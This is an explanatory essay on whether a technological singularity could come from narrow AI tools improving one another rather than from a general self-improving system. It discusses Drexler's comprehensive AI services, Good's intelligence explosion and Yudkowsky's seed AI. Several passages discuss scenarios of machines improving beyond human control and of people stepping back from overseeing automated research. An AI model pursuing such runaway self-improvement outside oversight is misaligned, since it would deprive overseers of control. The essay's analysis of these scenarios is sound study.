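# Can a singularity arise from narrow AI, without general intelligence?

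## What "singularity", "narrow AI" and "self-improvement" mean here

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or strange for people to follow or predict. In the best-known account, which the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion, people build a machine with general intelligence, that machine designs a better one, and the process accelerates beyond human control. General intelligence means the ability to learn and solve problems across most of the fields in which people can. Writers have given much less attention to whether a singularity needs such a machine. Much of the software that engineers rely on is specialised, meaning that each program can do only one kind of job, sometimes better than any person.

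Suppose one program lays out circuits, another searches laboratory measurements for patterns, and a third adjusts designs to make them cheaper or faster. The first designs a faster chip. The second, running on that chip, finds a pattern in how an alloy behaves. The third uses that pattern to design a better part for the machines that make chips. The question is whether the programs could keep improving one another in this way until nobody could follow the results, even though none of them contains any information about the others' work.

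People who answer yes and people who answer no often have different events in mind, so the terms need sorting out first.

### Versions of the singularity

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) used the word "singularity" early on in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial essay on his friend. He recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. The change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. This remark is one sentence in an essay of nearly fifty pages, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. Ulam describes technology as a whole accelerating, and specialised programs could contribute to that as well as anything else could.

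The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the term famous and gave it a narrower sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could happen: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Once a greater intelligence drives progress, he argued, it can produce a still greater one in less time, and the models people use to think about the future stop working. Vinge explained his choice of word, which does not require anything to become infinite, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005). In mathematics a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and in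 physics it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

Vinge knew Ulam's sentence and thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and wrote that without it we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". His definition therefore excludes a singularity from narrow AI. If specialised programs doubled the pace of invention every year until engineers could no longer explain the devices they were installing, Vinge would call the result a glut. We can't tell from his definition whether this could happen, though, and the label might not matter much to people living through it.

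In the same essay, Vinge imagined how the singularity might fail to arrive. Computer hardware would stop improving because people could not automate the complicated design work that further improvement required. The machines would be very powerful, but progress would end. Automating design work is a task for specialised tools. If they can do it well enough, that particular reason for a halt disappears, whether or not any machine becomes generally intelligent.

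A third version takes the mathematics literally. For Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a singularity is "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time". Exponential growth does not qualify, since a quantity that doubles every ten years is still finite at any date you care to name. The doublings have to come closer and closer together. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, supplied the classic example when they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, covering about two thousand years:

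N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

Here N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left before a critical date. The population roughly doubles each time τ halves, so it reaches infinity when τ reaches zero. The fit put the critical date at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, which the article's title gave as Friday, 13 November 2026. One year before that date, the formula gives 179 billion people. When the day came, Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the world population was a little over 8 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern told her that the projections had stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. The formula then failed because people chose to have fewer children, which it did not account for.

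Hardly anyone expects a literal singularity in technology. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably forbid one, but he adds that present computers are so far from the physical limits that approaching them would still be transformative. Physics would stop a runaway of general or specialised machines equally, so the literal meaning does little to distinguish the two.

There are other versions of the singularity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, sorted the debate into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and complained that writers mix them freely. He listed "intelligence explosion", in which smarter systems make themselves smarter still, separately from "self improving technology",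 in which better technology speeds up the development of better technology. The second is not defined in terms of intelligence, and it includes the loop of circuit program, pattern finder and optimiser. Sandberg also distinguished a local singularity, in which one entity or small group advances far ahead of the rest, from a global one that spreads over the whole economy. A network of specialised tools in many hands would more naturally produce the global kind.

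Vinge's definition rules out a singularity from narrow AI, and under the literal definition, probably no kind of machine could produce one. The question remains open under the broad definition, in which a singularity is the point where people can no longer follow or predict technological change. From here on, "singularity" without a qualifier has this broad sense.

### Narrow and general

A narrow AI is a system that works on one kind of task and cannot do unrelated ones. Route planners and programs that read handwritten postcodes are examples. No sharp line separates narrow systems from general ones. A conventional chess program plays only chess. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go with one training method, but needed a separate training run and network for each game. A speech recogniser handles speech on any subject but can only transcribe it. Large language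 models write code, translate and answer questions about law, which makes them much closer to general systems.

Breadth and strength are different, though easy to confuse. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any person, but it is extremely narrow. Improvement at a narrow task can also reach a limit. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved, so a program that plays it perfectly cannot improve further. Chip design and drug discovery leave much more room for improvement than checkers, but nobody knows how much.

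A method can also be much broader than any program that uses it. The same search technique can design an antenna or a railway timetable once a person has described the problem to it. A large collection of narrow programs might together cover most of engineering. Someone could fairly object that such a collection would itself be a general intelligence. In the question, "narrow" describes each program individually, which leaves open whether the collection is general.

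### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them, and breeds from those that score best. The scores come from an evaluator, called the fitness function, which can be a simulator, a test or a physical experiment. When the candidates are computer programs, the method is called genetic programming.

A toy problem that shows all the parts is to find the five-bit string with the most ones. The answer is 11111, but the algorithm doesn't have access to it. It submits a string and gets back the number of ones as a score. Suppose it starts with four random strings: 11001 (score 3), 00010 (score 1), 10010 (score 2) and 00000 (score 0).

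Selection comes first. The algorithm keeps the two best strings, 11001 and 10010, as parents and deletes the others. (Real versions usually give weaker candidates some chance to breed, so that the population does not become uniform too soon.)

The next step is crossover, in which the algorithm cuts both parents at the same place and swaps their tails to make two children. A cut after the third bit splits the parents into 110|01 and 100|10, and the swap gives 11010 and 10001. Cutting the same parents after the fourth bit gives two more children, 11000 and 10011.

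Then mutation flips each bit with a small probability, say one in twenty. Suppose it flips two bits. It turns the first bit of 11000 into a zero, leaving 01000, which is worse. It also turns the third bit of 10011 into a one, giving 10111, which scores 4 and beats everything so far.

The second generation repeats the steps. The best two strings are now 10111 and 11010. Cutting them after the second bit and swapping tails gives 10010 and 11111, and cutting after the third bit gives 10110 and 11011. Mutation happens to flip no bits, so the new generation contains 11111, the answer to the search.

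| Population | Strings and scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 11001 (3), 00010 (1), 10010 (2), 00000 (0) | 1.5 |
| First generation | 11010 (3), 10001 (2), 01000 (1), 10111 (4) | 2.5 |
| Second generation | 10010 (2), 11111 (5), 10110 (3), 11011 (4) | 3.5 |

None of the four starting strings had a one in the third place, so cutting and swapping them could not have produced 11111 on its own. The mutation supplied that bit, and crossover then combined it with the good bits that other strings already had.

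With five bits there are only 32 strings, so a computer could try them all. With 300 bits there are more strings than atoms in the observable universe, and a method that moves from good candidates to better ones becomes useful. The same loop can design circuits if the bits stand for a circuit's components and connections, and a circuit simulator replaces the counting of ones. The loop needs no theory of electronics, because the simulator contains all the electronics the process uses. A person chose the simulator, what the bits stand for and what deserves a high score. After the toy program produces 11111, it keeps shuffling bits without improving, because no string can score higher and the program cannot set itself a harder problem.

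### What data mining finds, and what it lacks

Data mining is the search of large bodies of data for patterns that nobody specified in advance. A factory might have records of 1,000 batches of a component, 40 of which failed inspection. Each record gives details such as the day, supplier, machine and humidity. A mining program compares failure rates across the possible combinations of these details. It might report that 20 of the 100 batches made on a Monday failed, a rate of 20 per cent against 4 per cent overall, even though nobody had told it to check Mondays.

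This is useful, and a person leafing through the records might have missed it. But the program has no model of why the failures happen. The furnace may cool over the weekend and need hours to settle, material delivered on Sundays may get damp in the yard, or an inexperienced crew may work the Monday shift. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the program has no basis for favouring one. An engineer could test the first explanation by leaving the furnace running for a few weekends and seeing whether the Monday failures stopped. The mining program cannot run such an experiment, and it has no goal of reducing failures that would call for one.

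The program can also report patterns that are due to chance. If it checks 2,000 combinations, and chance alone makes one in a hundred look striking, it will report about twenty meaningless patterns. Testing them on new data would eliminate most of them, but someone has to arrange for that data.

A genetic algorithm has some of what data mining lacks, since its evaluator serves as a goal and each candidate it tests is a small experiment. In its plain form, however, it keeps only the current population and no record of general patterns, so people have understandably thought of combining such tools.

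### Three kinds of improvement

"Self-improvement" is probably the most slippery term of all. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of AI agents that improve over time, offer a notation that helps. They write one step of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

X is the thing being improved, Φ is the feedback about it, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and selects which to keep. The subscript k counts the steps. The kind of improvement this describes depends on what X is.

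An AI may improve a product without improving itself. A genetic algorithm that designs antennas produces better antennas, but its search works exactly the same way after a thousand of them as it did for the first.

The improvement may be to another tool. If the same algorithm speeds up a circuit simulator, it helps all the people and programs that use the simulator to design circuits, but the algorithm itself doesn't change.

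The thing being improved may also be I, the improver's own method. A genetic algorithm, for example, can evolve its own mutation rate or even its crossover rules. If that works, the next round of search is better than the last because the search method has changed. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which such gains raise the ability to make further gains.

Running a tool on itself is not enough to make it better at improving itself. Yampolskiy describes a program that rewrites code to make it faster, applied to its own code. In his illustrative figures, the first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes the gains reach zero. The program now runs faster, but it still uses the same rules for spotting waste, and it has already removed all the waste those rules can spot. Similarly, he says a system that buys more memory has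 not become better at improving itself, whereas one that engineers a faster type of memory may have. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives an easy test, which is "whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement is produced". Designing a better antenna fails this test because it does not change how the next antenna is designed.

By that standard, little of the improvement so far has been recursive. Yampolskiy sorted software into three levels. Self-modifying programs merely change their code, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Self-improving programs get better within a fixed method, and recursively self-improving programs also improve their ability to improve. He put genetic algorithms on the middle level because they tune candidates against a well-understood fitness function and make quick early gains that then slow down, without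 turning into a fundamentally more capable method. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), no deployed system had convincingly reached his top level as of July 2026. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system gets better against a fixed outside evaluator. The five-bit search is a simple example, with a maximum score of 5. Open-ended improvement, in their sense, would also change the criteria or the machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard.

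Hutter nevertheless includes genetic algorithms in a list of routes to a singularity. The routes are mind uploading, software that reasons from stored knowledge, agents that learn from experience, the awakening of the Internet, and "self-evolving intelligent systems", under which he puts genetic algorithms and artificial life. This last entry is about evolving *intelligent* systems, and Hutter goes on to assume a society of software agents clever enough to build their own successors. Genetic algorithms would then lead to a singularity by first producing general intelligence, so the entry doesn't support the narrow route. Yampolskiy was describing genetic algorithms as they stood, so his claim is compatible with Hutter's.

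The narrow route instead needs a loop that runs through several tools. If one program improves a second and the second improves the first, the pair may become better at making improvements, even though neither has changed its own method. Yampolskiy calls this indirect recursive improvement. His main example is people using ever better software tools to write better AI software, and he adds that several artificial systems might do it together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that recursive improvement need not mean one AI rewriting itself. The loop can pass through AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computing equipment, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. That condition is hard to meet, because a better component does not always make a better whole. If a laboratory needs six weeks to cast and test each new alloy, a circuit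 program that finishes in an hour instead of a day will hardly shorten the cycle.

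## The view that specialised tools improving one another could be enough

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has made the most detailed case for this view. His report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), describes advanced AI as a growing set of services. In a summary of the report, the AI researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task within limits on its time, its resources and the results it has to deliver. Examples include programs that translate books or lay out circuits. Drexler's end point is *comprehensive AI services*, a collection that can do any task people want done, including developing new services.

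Drexler agrees with Good that an intelligence explosion could happen. He thinks it would come from improvements to the whole stock of methods, programs and hardware from which people build AI, rather than from the single self-rewriting general machine (a seed AI) that most writers who took up Good's idea pictured. He sees "no obvious limits" to the pace of these improvements, so the result would also be a singularity in the broad sense.

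### The argument step by step

Drexler begins by describing research and development as a collection of tasks. In AI, one group devises training algorithms, another writes benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), and others search for better network designs or lay out chips. These tasks depend on one another only loosely, and none of them requires a worker who is good at everything.

The next step in the argument is that machines can take over such tasks one at a time. By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for new neural network designs, better rules for adjusting a network during training, and good hyperparameters, which are the settings chosen before training starts. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as his report, Drexler (2018) recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that one such job would require human judgement. Drexler asked in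 reply whether that person took AI seriously. DeepMind then published a paper on a program that chose hyperparameters better than people did.

AI research is itself a collection of tasks like these. Drexler argues that advances in AI will gradually let machines speed up all human tasks. Since the parts of AI research that machines don't yet do are human tasks, he concludes that these advances will let machines speed up all of AI research. Better research tools would then bring the next advance sooner.

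The deduction is valid, but it depends almost entirely on its first premise, which Drexler states as a hypothesis. He is addressing readers who already expect AI to match people at everything eventually, and his argument offers little to persuade someone who doubts that a machine will ever think of a question worth asking. Drexler expected people to supply the fundamental innovations, and to define the spaces in which the programs search, "for some time to come". He argues that partial automation still speeds up improvement. If a program can build and test a researcher's idea in a day instead of a month, good ideas turn into better tools sooner, whoever had them. He calls the automation "asymptotically" complete, meaning that services keep getting broader and better, though he admitted in the talk that he was probably abusing the word. He set no date by which the services would cover everything.

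None of this requires a program that modifies itself. In one of Drexler's examples, a fleet of self-driving cars sends a development centre the experience of millions of miles a day. The centre uses it to build a better driving program, tests that program and installs it in every car. The cars improve without rewriting their own software. A self-modifying agent would have to do the work of both the centre and the car, and Drexler sees no advantage in combining them. If the centre's tools also improve from one round to the next, the process is what Yampolskiy calls indirect recursive improvement.

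### One pass through the pipeline

Drexler sketches how a set of services could carry out an engineering project. He doesn't work through a particular case, so suppose a company wants a chip for training neural networks that uses half as much electricity as its current one.

The company's engineers give a conversational service descriptions, sketches and references to older chips. The service prompts them for anything they left out, such as whether they would accept a slower chip, and then writes an informal description of the product. A second service turns that description into technical specifications for power use, calculations per second and maximum temperature. The engineers check both the description and the specifications, and revise their request if the specifications show that they asked for the wrong thing.

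The core of the process generates and tests designs. One service proposes layouts, another simulates them, and a third scores the results against the specifications and unstated requirements, such as that the chip shouldn't crack when it warms up. This works much like a genetic algorithm, with the simulator and the scoring service as its evaluator. Good designs go into a shared library for later projects to start from.

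Other services look for faults and compare the best designs with competing ones. The company receives several options, perhaps a cheap one and one that runs cooler, with the estimated costs and risks of each. People decide which one to build, if any. Once the chip is in use, a monitoring service reports how it performs.

The project's new chip then helps improve the services that designed it. Other services do AI research and use the results to build new versions of the layout, simulation and scoring programs. The chip lets them train those versions faster, and reports on its performance show where the simulator was wrong. The next project starts with a better chip and a better chip designer, even though no service had the job of improving itself.

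How fast tools can improve one another depends on what people do in the process. When a person performs one of the steps, which Drexler calls participation, the later steps may have to wait. People can set goals and judge results (guidance) and watch for danger (monitoring) without delaying the work. He thinks people could give up participation in basic research on algorithms and training methods, because its results have no direct effect on the world until someone applies them. People would stay involved for longer in developing products like the chip, because that work includes finding out what the customer wants.

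The distinction between participation and guidance looks hard to maintain. If the research services produce a thousand new methods a day, whoever judges them will either slow the process or stop judging most of the methods. Drexler suggests that people's judgements could help train the services that direct research, which would then allocate effort on their own. In that case, the speed of the loop would depend on how well those services had learned what makes research worth doing.

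### Automatic differentiation and the tools that followed

In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argues that the process has already begun. His first example is automatic differentiation, a technique for calculating the gradients needed to train neural networks. A network contains many adjustable values, often millions or more, and the gradient gives the rate at which the network's error would change if each value went up slightly. Researchers used to derive the formulas for the gradient by hand for each new family of networks and then write the code, which was slow and led to mistakes.

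Automatic differentiation breaks a calculation into elementary steps, finds the rate of change of each, and multiplies those rates together. Suppose a tiny network has one adjustable value, currently 2, and should turn the input 3 into 5. It multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 6, so it misses by 1, and its error is the square of the miss, which is also 1. Multiplying by the input has a rate of change of 3, subtracting the target has a rate of 1, and squaring the miss has a rate of twice the miss, or 2. The product of these rates is 6, so raising the adjustable value by 0.01 should raise the error by about 0.06. The new error is 1.0609. A large network needs the same procedure for far more steps.

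The software package Theano and its successors calculated gradients automatically, so a researcher could try a new kind of network without deriving them by hand. In his essay, Drexler credits this automation, large datasets and fast graphics processors with setting off the deep learning revolution.

A program for automatic differentiation is an extremely narrow tool with no knowledge of language or images, yet it sped up research on both. This is good evidence that a narrow tool can speed up a whole field. But the program is conventional software written by people, who also had the ideas it helped them test, so the example is poor evidence that narrow tools could keep the acceleration going by themselves. Drexler doesn't claim that they do so yet, and describes the present feedback as "human-mediated".

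His more recent examples include programs for choosing hyperparameters, which often reduce the computation needed at least tenfold compared with a simple search over a grid of values, and tools that write efficient code for graphics processors. He says that removing one bottleneck brings only a modest gain, while removing all of them would mean a revolution. He also argues that coordinating the tools is just another task, so that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". Yet in the same essay he gives the jobs of understanding requests, using tools and reviewing results to language models, which are far from narrow, so the part that coordinates the specialised tools is not itself specialised.

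The same problem affects more recent evidence that machines are taking over AI research. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic says it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which is speeding up its work. It adds that no system can yet design its own successor without help, and that this outcome is not inevitable. The growing delegation supports Drexler's premise that machines can take over AI research piece by piece. But the systems are presumably Anthropic's own Claude models, which are general-purpose language models, so its experience is little help in judging whether narrow programs could do the same.

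### Would specialists beat a generalist?

The usual reason to keep using narrow systems when general ones are available is that a specialist does better with the same resources. In *Book Review*, an essay on Drexler's report, Scott Alexander (2019) compares the human body with machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than the body can.

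The essay *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for a Future Fund prize, frames this as a bet between a single general AI and 1,000 different narrow networks. Both sides have equal training data, computing power and memory, and both pursue a real business or military objective. The author bets on the narrow networks, arguing that the general AI would need longer training and more checks because people could ask it to do so many things, and that it would be slow because it would have to run every request through an enormous network. The author offers no test results to support this.

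Drexler gives a better reason, based on how knowledge divides up. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them at the same time, and a firm that needs both gains little by merging their daily work. He also cites a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks from a pool of thousands. The small networks had the same design but specialised during training without being assigned specialties, and the arrangement allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. However, these networks were trained together inside one system, which leaves open whether separately built programs would do as well.

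The bet on specialised tools depends on whether learning one task helps with another. If it does, a generalist benefits from the data on every task, while a specialist benefits only from the data on its own. Otherwise, a generalist gains nothing from its breadth. Shah thinks the history of AI favours integration. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned the whole path from raw input to final output overtook systems whose designers had divided the work into stages, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. He expects services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, and more integrated systems to replace them later. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services), adds that people reuse most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, building these once would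 probably be more efficient.

A commenter on Shah's summary, writing as lemonhope, proposed training one network to play the video game Mario and another to translate Greek, then connecting their inner layers to see how strong the connections become. If either network could use the other's processing, training should strengthen the connections.

Language models have since strengthened Shah's side of this dispute. A single model now translates, writes code and proves theorems, tasks that Drexler expected largely separate systems to do. The narrow route can still work even if general models do better at some tasks, as long as a set of specialised tools is good enough to speed up research and cheap or controllable enough that people keep using it.

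### A single narrow program

A single narrow tool might even be enough. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defines general AI by how humanity has changed the world: people work out how to work things out, and use what they learn to make powerful things. He thinks a fairly narrow AI could threaten humanity's existence, or help to secure it, without being general in this sense. This AI would only search configurations of atoms until it found ways to do atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects with every atom in its intended place.

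This would be a search like the one for the five-bit string, but over arrangements of atoms instead of bits. It would work only if the evaluator could predict whether an arrangement holds together, whether it works as a machine part, and whether existing equipment can make it. Benson-Tilsen mentions the example in passing and doesn't discuss how to build such an evaluator. His example also describes one enormous invention, which need not lead to continuing acceleration. It could still bring about a singularity in the broad sense if the new machines changed the world too fast for people to follow, but it would not meet Vinge's definition because it need not produce superhuman intelligence.

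### If the services cover everything, is the whole a general intelligence?

Drexler's complete collection can do any task, so it is fully open to the objection that a large enough set of narrow programs would itself be a general intelligence.

Drexler accepts most of this. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the "C" (comprehensive) in CAIS plays the role of the "G" (general) in AGI, or artificial general intelligence. In the report he adds that a broad and well-integrated set of services *is* general artificial intelligence. His view differs from the familiar picture mainly in not assuming that such intelligence has to belong to a single agent, a system that pursues goals by planning and acting in the world. An individual service can still be an agent, such as a self-driving car, but the car's task ends when the trip does.

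Shah explains how a collection of services can be general even though there will always be some task for which nobody has built one. Building a service is also a task, so a service that makes services can handle a new kind of request by training a new program or combining old ones. Drexler pictures the existing services as tiles on a floor. A request that falls through a gap lands on a second floor, where slower and more expensive programs learn to make the missing tile. Below that is a third floor of AI research systems, which can try new designs, training methods and data. The lower floors make the collection general, so the question is whether narrow programs could do the work there.

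Much of that work is coordination. Drexler proposes representing tasks and services as long lists of numbers, as neural networks already do with words, pictures and products. Similar things get similar lists, so a system could send each task to the service with the most similar list. The retailer Alibaba was already using this kind of lookup to recommend products, with billions of items and customers. So matching a task to a service doesn't take general intelligence, provided that a suitable service exists. But a request to stop a new crop disease isn't close to any one service. Something first has to turn it into a plan with many parts, which a lookup can't do.

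Ngo similarly thinks that an overseer able to combine modules for arbitrary new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. He also doubts that every task can be divided into separate parts. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, he relied on an overall impression of them that he had formed through conversations and reading, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the comments. Ngo guesses that Drexler would describe the overseer as a further set of limited services, and says their real disagreement would then be about how well such a set could compete.

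Shah posted part of Drexler's emailed reply to criticism of this kind. Drexler attributed the belief that a single agent would be more flexible or efficient to an "illusion of simplicity". He argued that people put the machinery in a closed box and then treat the box as simple, but a box that can do both chemistry and law has to contain whatever chemistry and law require. This is a fair answer to the claim that a single general system would be easier to design, but it doesn't address Shah's point that training may find a better internal organisation than designers can. The distinction between a single system and a set of services is also not always clear. Another commenter, jvmncs, described a language model that supplies a translator, a text classifier and a keyboard's auto-correction, and learns from the errors of all three, which could be described as four services or one system.

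Alexander raises the problem of tasks with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People handle them with common sense acquired in thousands of other fields. Alexander says Drexler agrees that such tasks may need systems that reason across many fields and learn as they go, but still calls what they do a service. Used this way, "service" covers much more than narrow AI. Drexler's abstract mentions new services "both narrow and broad", and Shah counts a program that makes plans as a service. If a service can reason about any subject, it is easier to believe that services are enough for a singularity, but this no longer bears on whether narrow programs are enough.

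### No general agent, or no general capability?

The debate mixes two claims. One is that progress can accelerate itself without a general agent, meaning a single system that plans and acts on its own goals in every field. The other is that the machines need no general capability, even spread across many programs.

The claim about agents holds up fairly well. In a comment on Shah's summary, John Maxwell suggests that generality and goal-directedness are probably independent. Developers could use a completely general learning algorithm inside every service without necessarily making any of the services more of an agent. Drexler's talk gives a similar example about knowledge, in which a superhuman translator might know all about chemistry, history and human motives and still only translate text.

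Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, asks how long such a world would stay free of general agents. Someone could assemble an agent by connecting a planning service to one that carries out plans and giving both access to the Internet. Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks someone will probably build a general agent unless others prevent it. Even then, if the services have already caused the acceleration by the time the agent appears, the acceleration did not depend on it.

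The claim about capability fails in Drexler's version because his first premise is that AI can come to do all human tasks, and by his own account a collection of programs that does so is generally intelligent. Such a collection might produce a singularity in Vinge's sense, since Vinge allowed for greater-than-human intelligence in a network as well as in a single computer. Each program could still be narrow, but only if narrow programs can do the planning and coordination. Nobody in this debate has shown that they can, and developers now give much of that work to language models.

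In a weaker version of this view, narrow tools do much of the research and people do the rest. Alexander reads Drexler roughly this way, writing that human researchers would still have to apply the services' results and that automating every part of AI research would be nobody's first choice. Drexler himself treats nearly complete automation as the natural outcome. But only the weaker version avoids the need for general intelligence in the machines, because people supply it when they choose the problems and divide them up. The process can then go only as fast as people can do that work.

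## The view that a general, self-improving system is needed

Good and Yudkowsky describe machines that have general intelligence and use it to improve their own design, so the process does not have to wait for people.

Proponents of this view use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013) distinguishes this from a general speed-up of technology or the economy in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

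### Good's argument

Good described the idea as early as 1959, according to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early thinking about the dangers of AI. The version that people cite comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
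2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each of these better machines could design a better one still.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the fifth step was unquestionable, but it depends on the fourth, which he assumes without stating and which could be false. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and builds a successor that scores 110. If each later gain is half the size of the one before, the next scores are 115 and 117.5, and no machine passes 120. If each machine instead scores 10 per cent higher than its designer, the fiftieth successor scores more than 11,000. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls the second assumption the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in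 a system's intelligence brings a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

The definition in the first step covers every intellectual activity, but the third step uses only one of them. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, starts the argument from a machine that surpasses people at designing AI. It seems a specialised program could do that, just as a chess program surpasses people at chess.

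Designing machines draws on many other activities. An engineer who wants a better processor has to know what programs people will run on it and how materials behave at very small scales. She also has to read about other people's experiments and judge which ideas to pursue. Designing an intelligent machine probably takes even more. Good thought that doing so required a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both, and his paper develops a theory of how groups of neurons represent meaning and memory. A machine that took over his work would need to know some neuroscience and psychology as well as engineering. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles later ones, designed by machines, would use.

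This makes it plausible that a good designer of machines must be fairly general. But the argument shows only that an ultraintelligent machine would be enough for an intelligence explosion, not that one is necessary. Many specialised programs might divide the design work between them, as Drexler proposes, though Yudkowsky gives reasons to doubt that they could.

### What a seed AI has to do

In an early mailing-list message, Yudkowsky says he invented the term "seed AI". He defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite the code and its overall architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. It repeats this until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to create new infrastructure, such as nanotechnology.

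In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) describes four levels at which a program might understand its own design. At the lowest level, it can rewrite code to run faster without changing the code's method.

At the next level, the program can identify what a piece of code is for. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first to come out. A programmer can build a stack as a numbered row of slots or as a chain in which each item is stored with the location of the next. The two versions look different in code but do the same job. A program that identified this shared purpose could replace one with the other when useful. Yudkowsky thought that identifying it unaided was already beyond the AI of 2002.

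At the third level, the AI can connect its code to its thinking. It can measure, for instance, how quickly it recalls a useful concept, trace the result to the algorithm responsible, and invent and test a replacement. At the highest level, it understands how all its parts together produce intelligence, so it can invent a new kind of mental process and fit it into the whole. Yudkowsky adds that being able to invent such things doesn't make them better than what the programmers had already written.

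He insists that general intelligence has to come before self-improvement. Access to its own code doesn't help a seed AI until it has some intelligence to apply, so self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". One of his reasons is that the parts of a mind depend on one another, as organs do. Removing someone's heart doesn't just make them slightly less efficient. Similarly, a program that speeds up an AI's memory by discarding rarely used items might ruin its planning, if the planner relied on those items. To avoid this, whatever makes the changes has to understand more than memory.

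Yudkowsky distinguishes widely useful methods from general minds. He calls neural networks and genetic algorithms only "generically intelligent", meaning they can work on any problem where small improvements are clear enough to guide the search.

He makes two concessions that support the narrow route. The first is that an immature seed AI would begin by improving small parts of itself, using clear measures of success that its programmers supplied. A specialised program can work in the same way. The second is that an AI with a built-in sense for code, comparable to human vision, might beat people at programming before it matched them overall. If programming skill can develop separately from general intelligence, much of the skill needed for AI research might too. Programs that now write code well are weak evidence for this, because most are language models with a broad range of other abilities.

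### The compiler that improves itself once

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion.) Yudkowsky's simplest example of a narrow tool whose self-improvement stalls is the optimising compiler, which is similar to Yampolskiy's code-rewriting program. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and an optimising compiler also makes the translated program run faster. Because a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can run it on its own source code.

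Suppose an optimising compiler takes 60 seconds to compile its own source code, producing a second copy that works 20 per cent faster and does the same job in 50 seconds. Running the second copy on the source code brings no further gain, because an optimising compiler has to preserve what a program does and change only its speed. The second copy applies the same rules to the same text and produces the same output ten seconds sooner. The third copy is therefore identical to the second, as are all later copies.

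Yudkowsky noticed an exception. A compiler might have so many possible optimisations to check that it runs out of time, in which case a faster copy would check more of them and find further savings. In his illustrative figures, the first pass makes the compiler 20 per cent faster than the original, the second brings the total to 24 per cent and the third to 24.8 per cent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total approaches a limit:

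20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 + … = 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25 per cent

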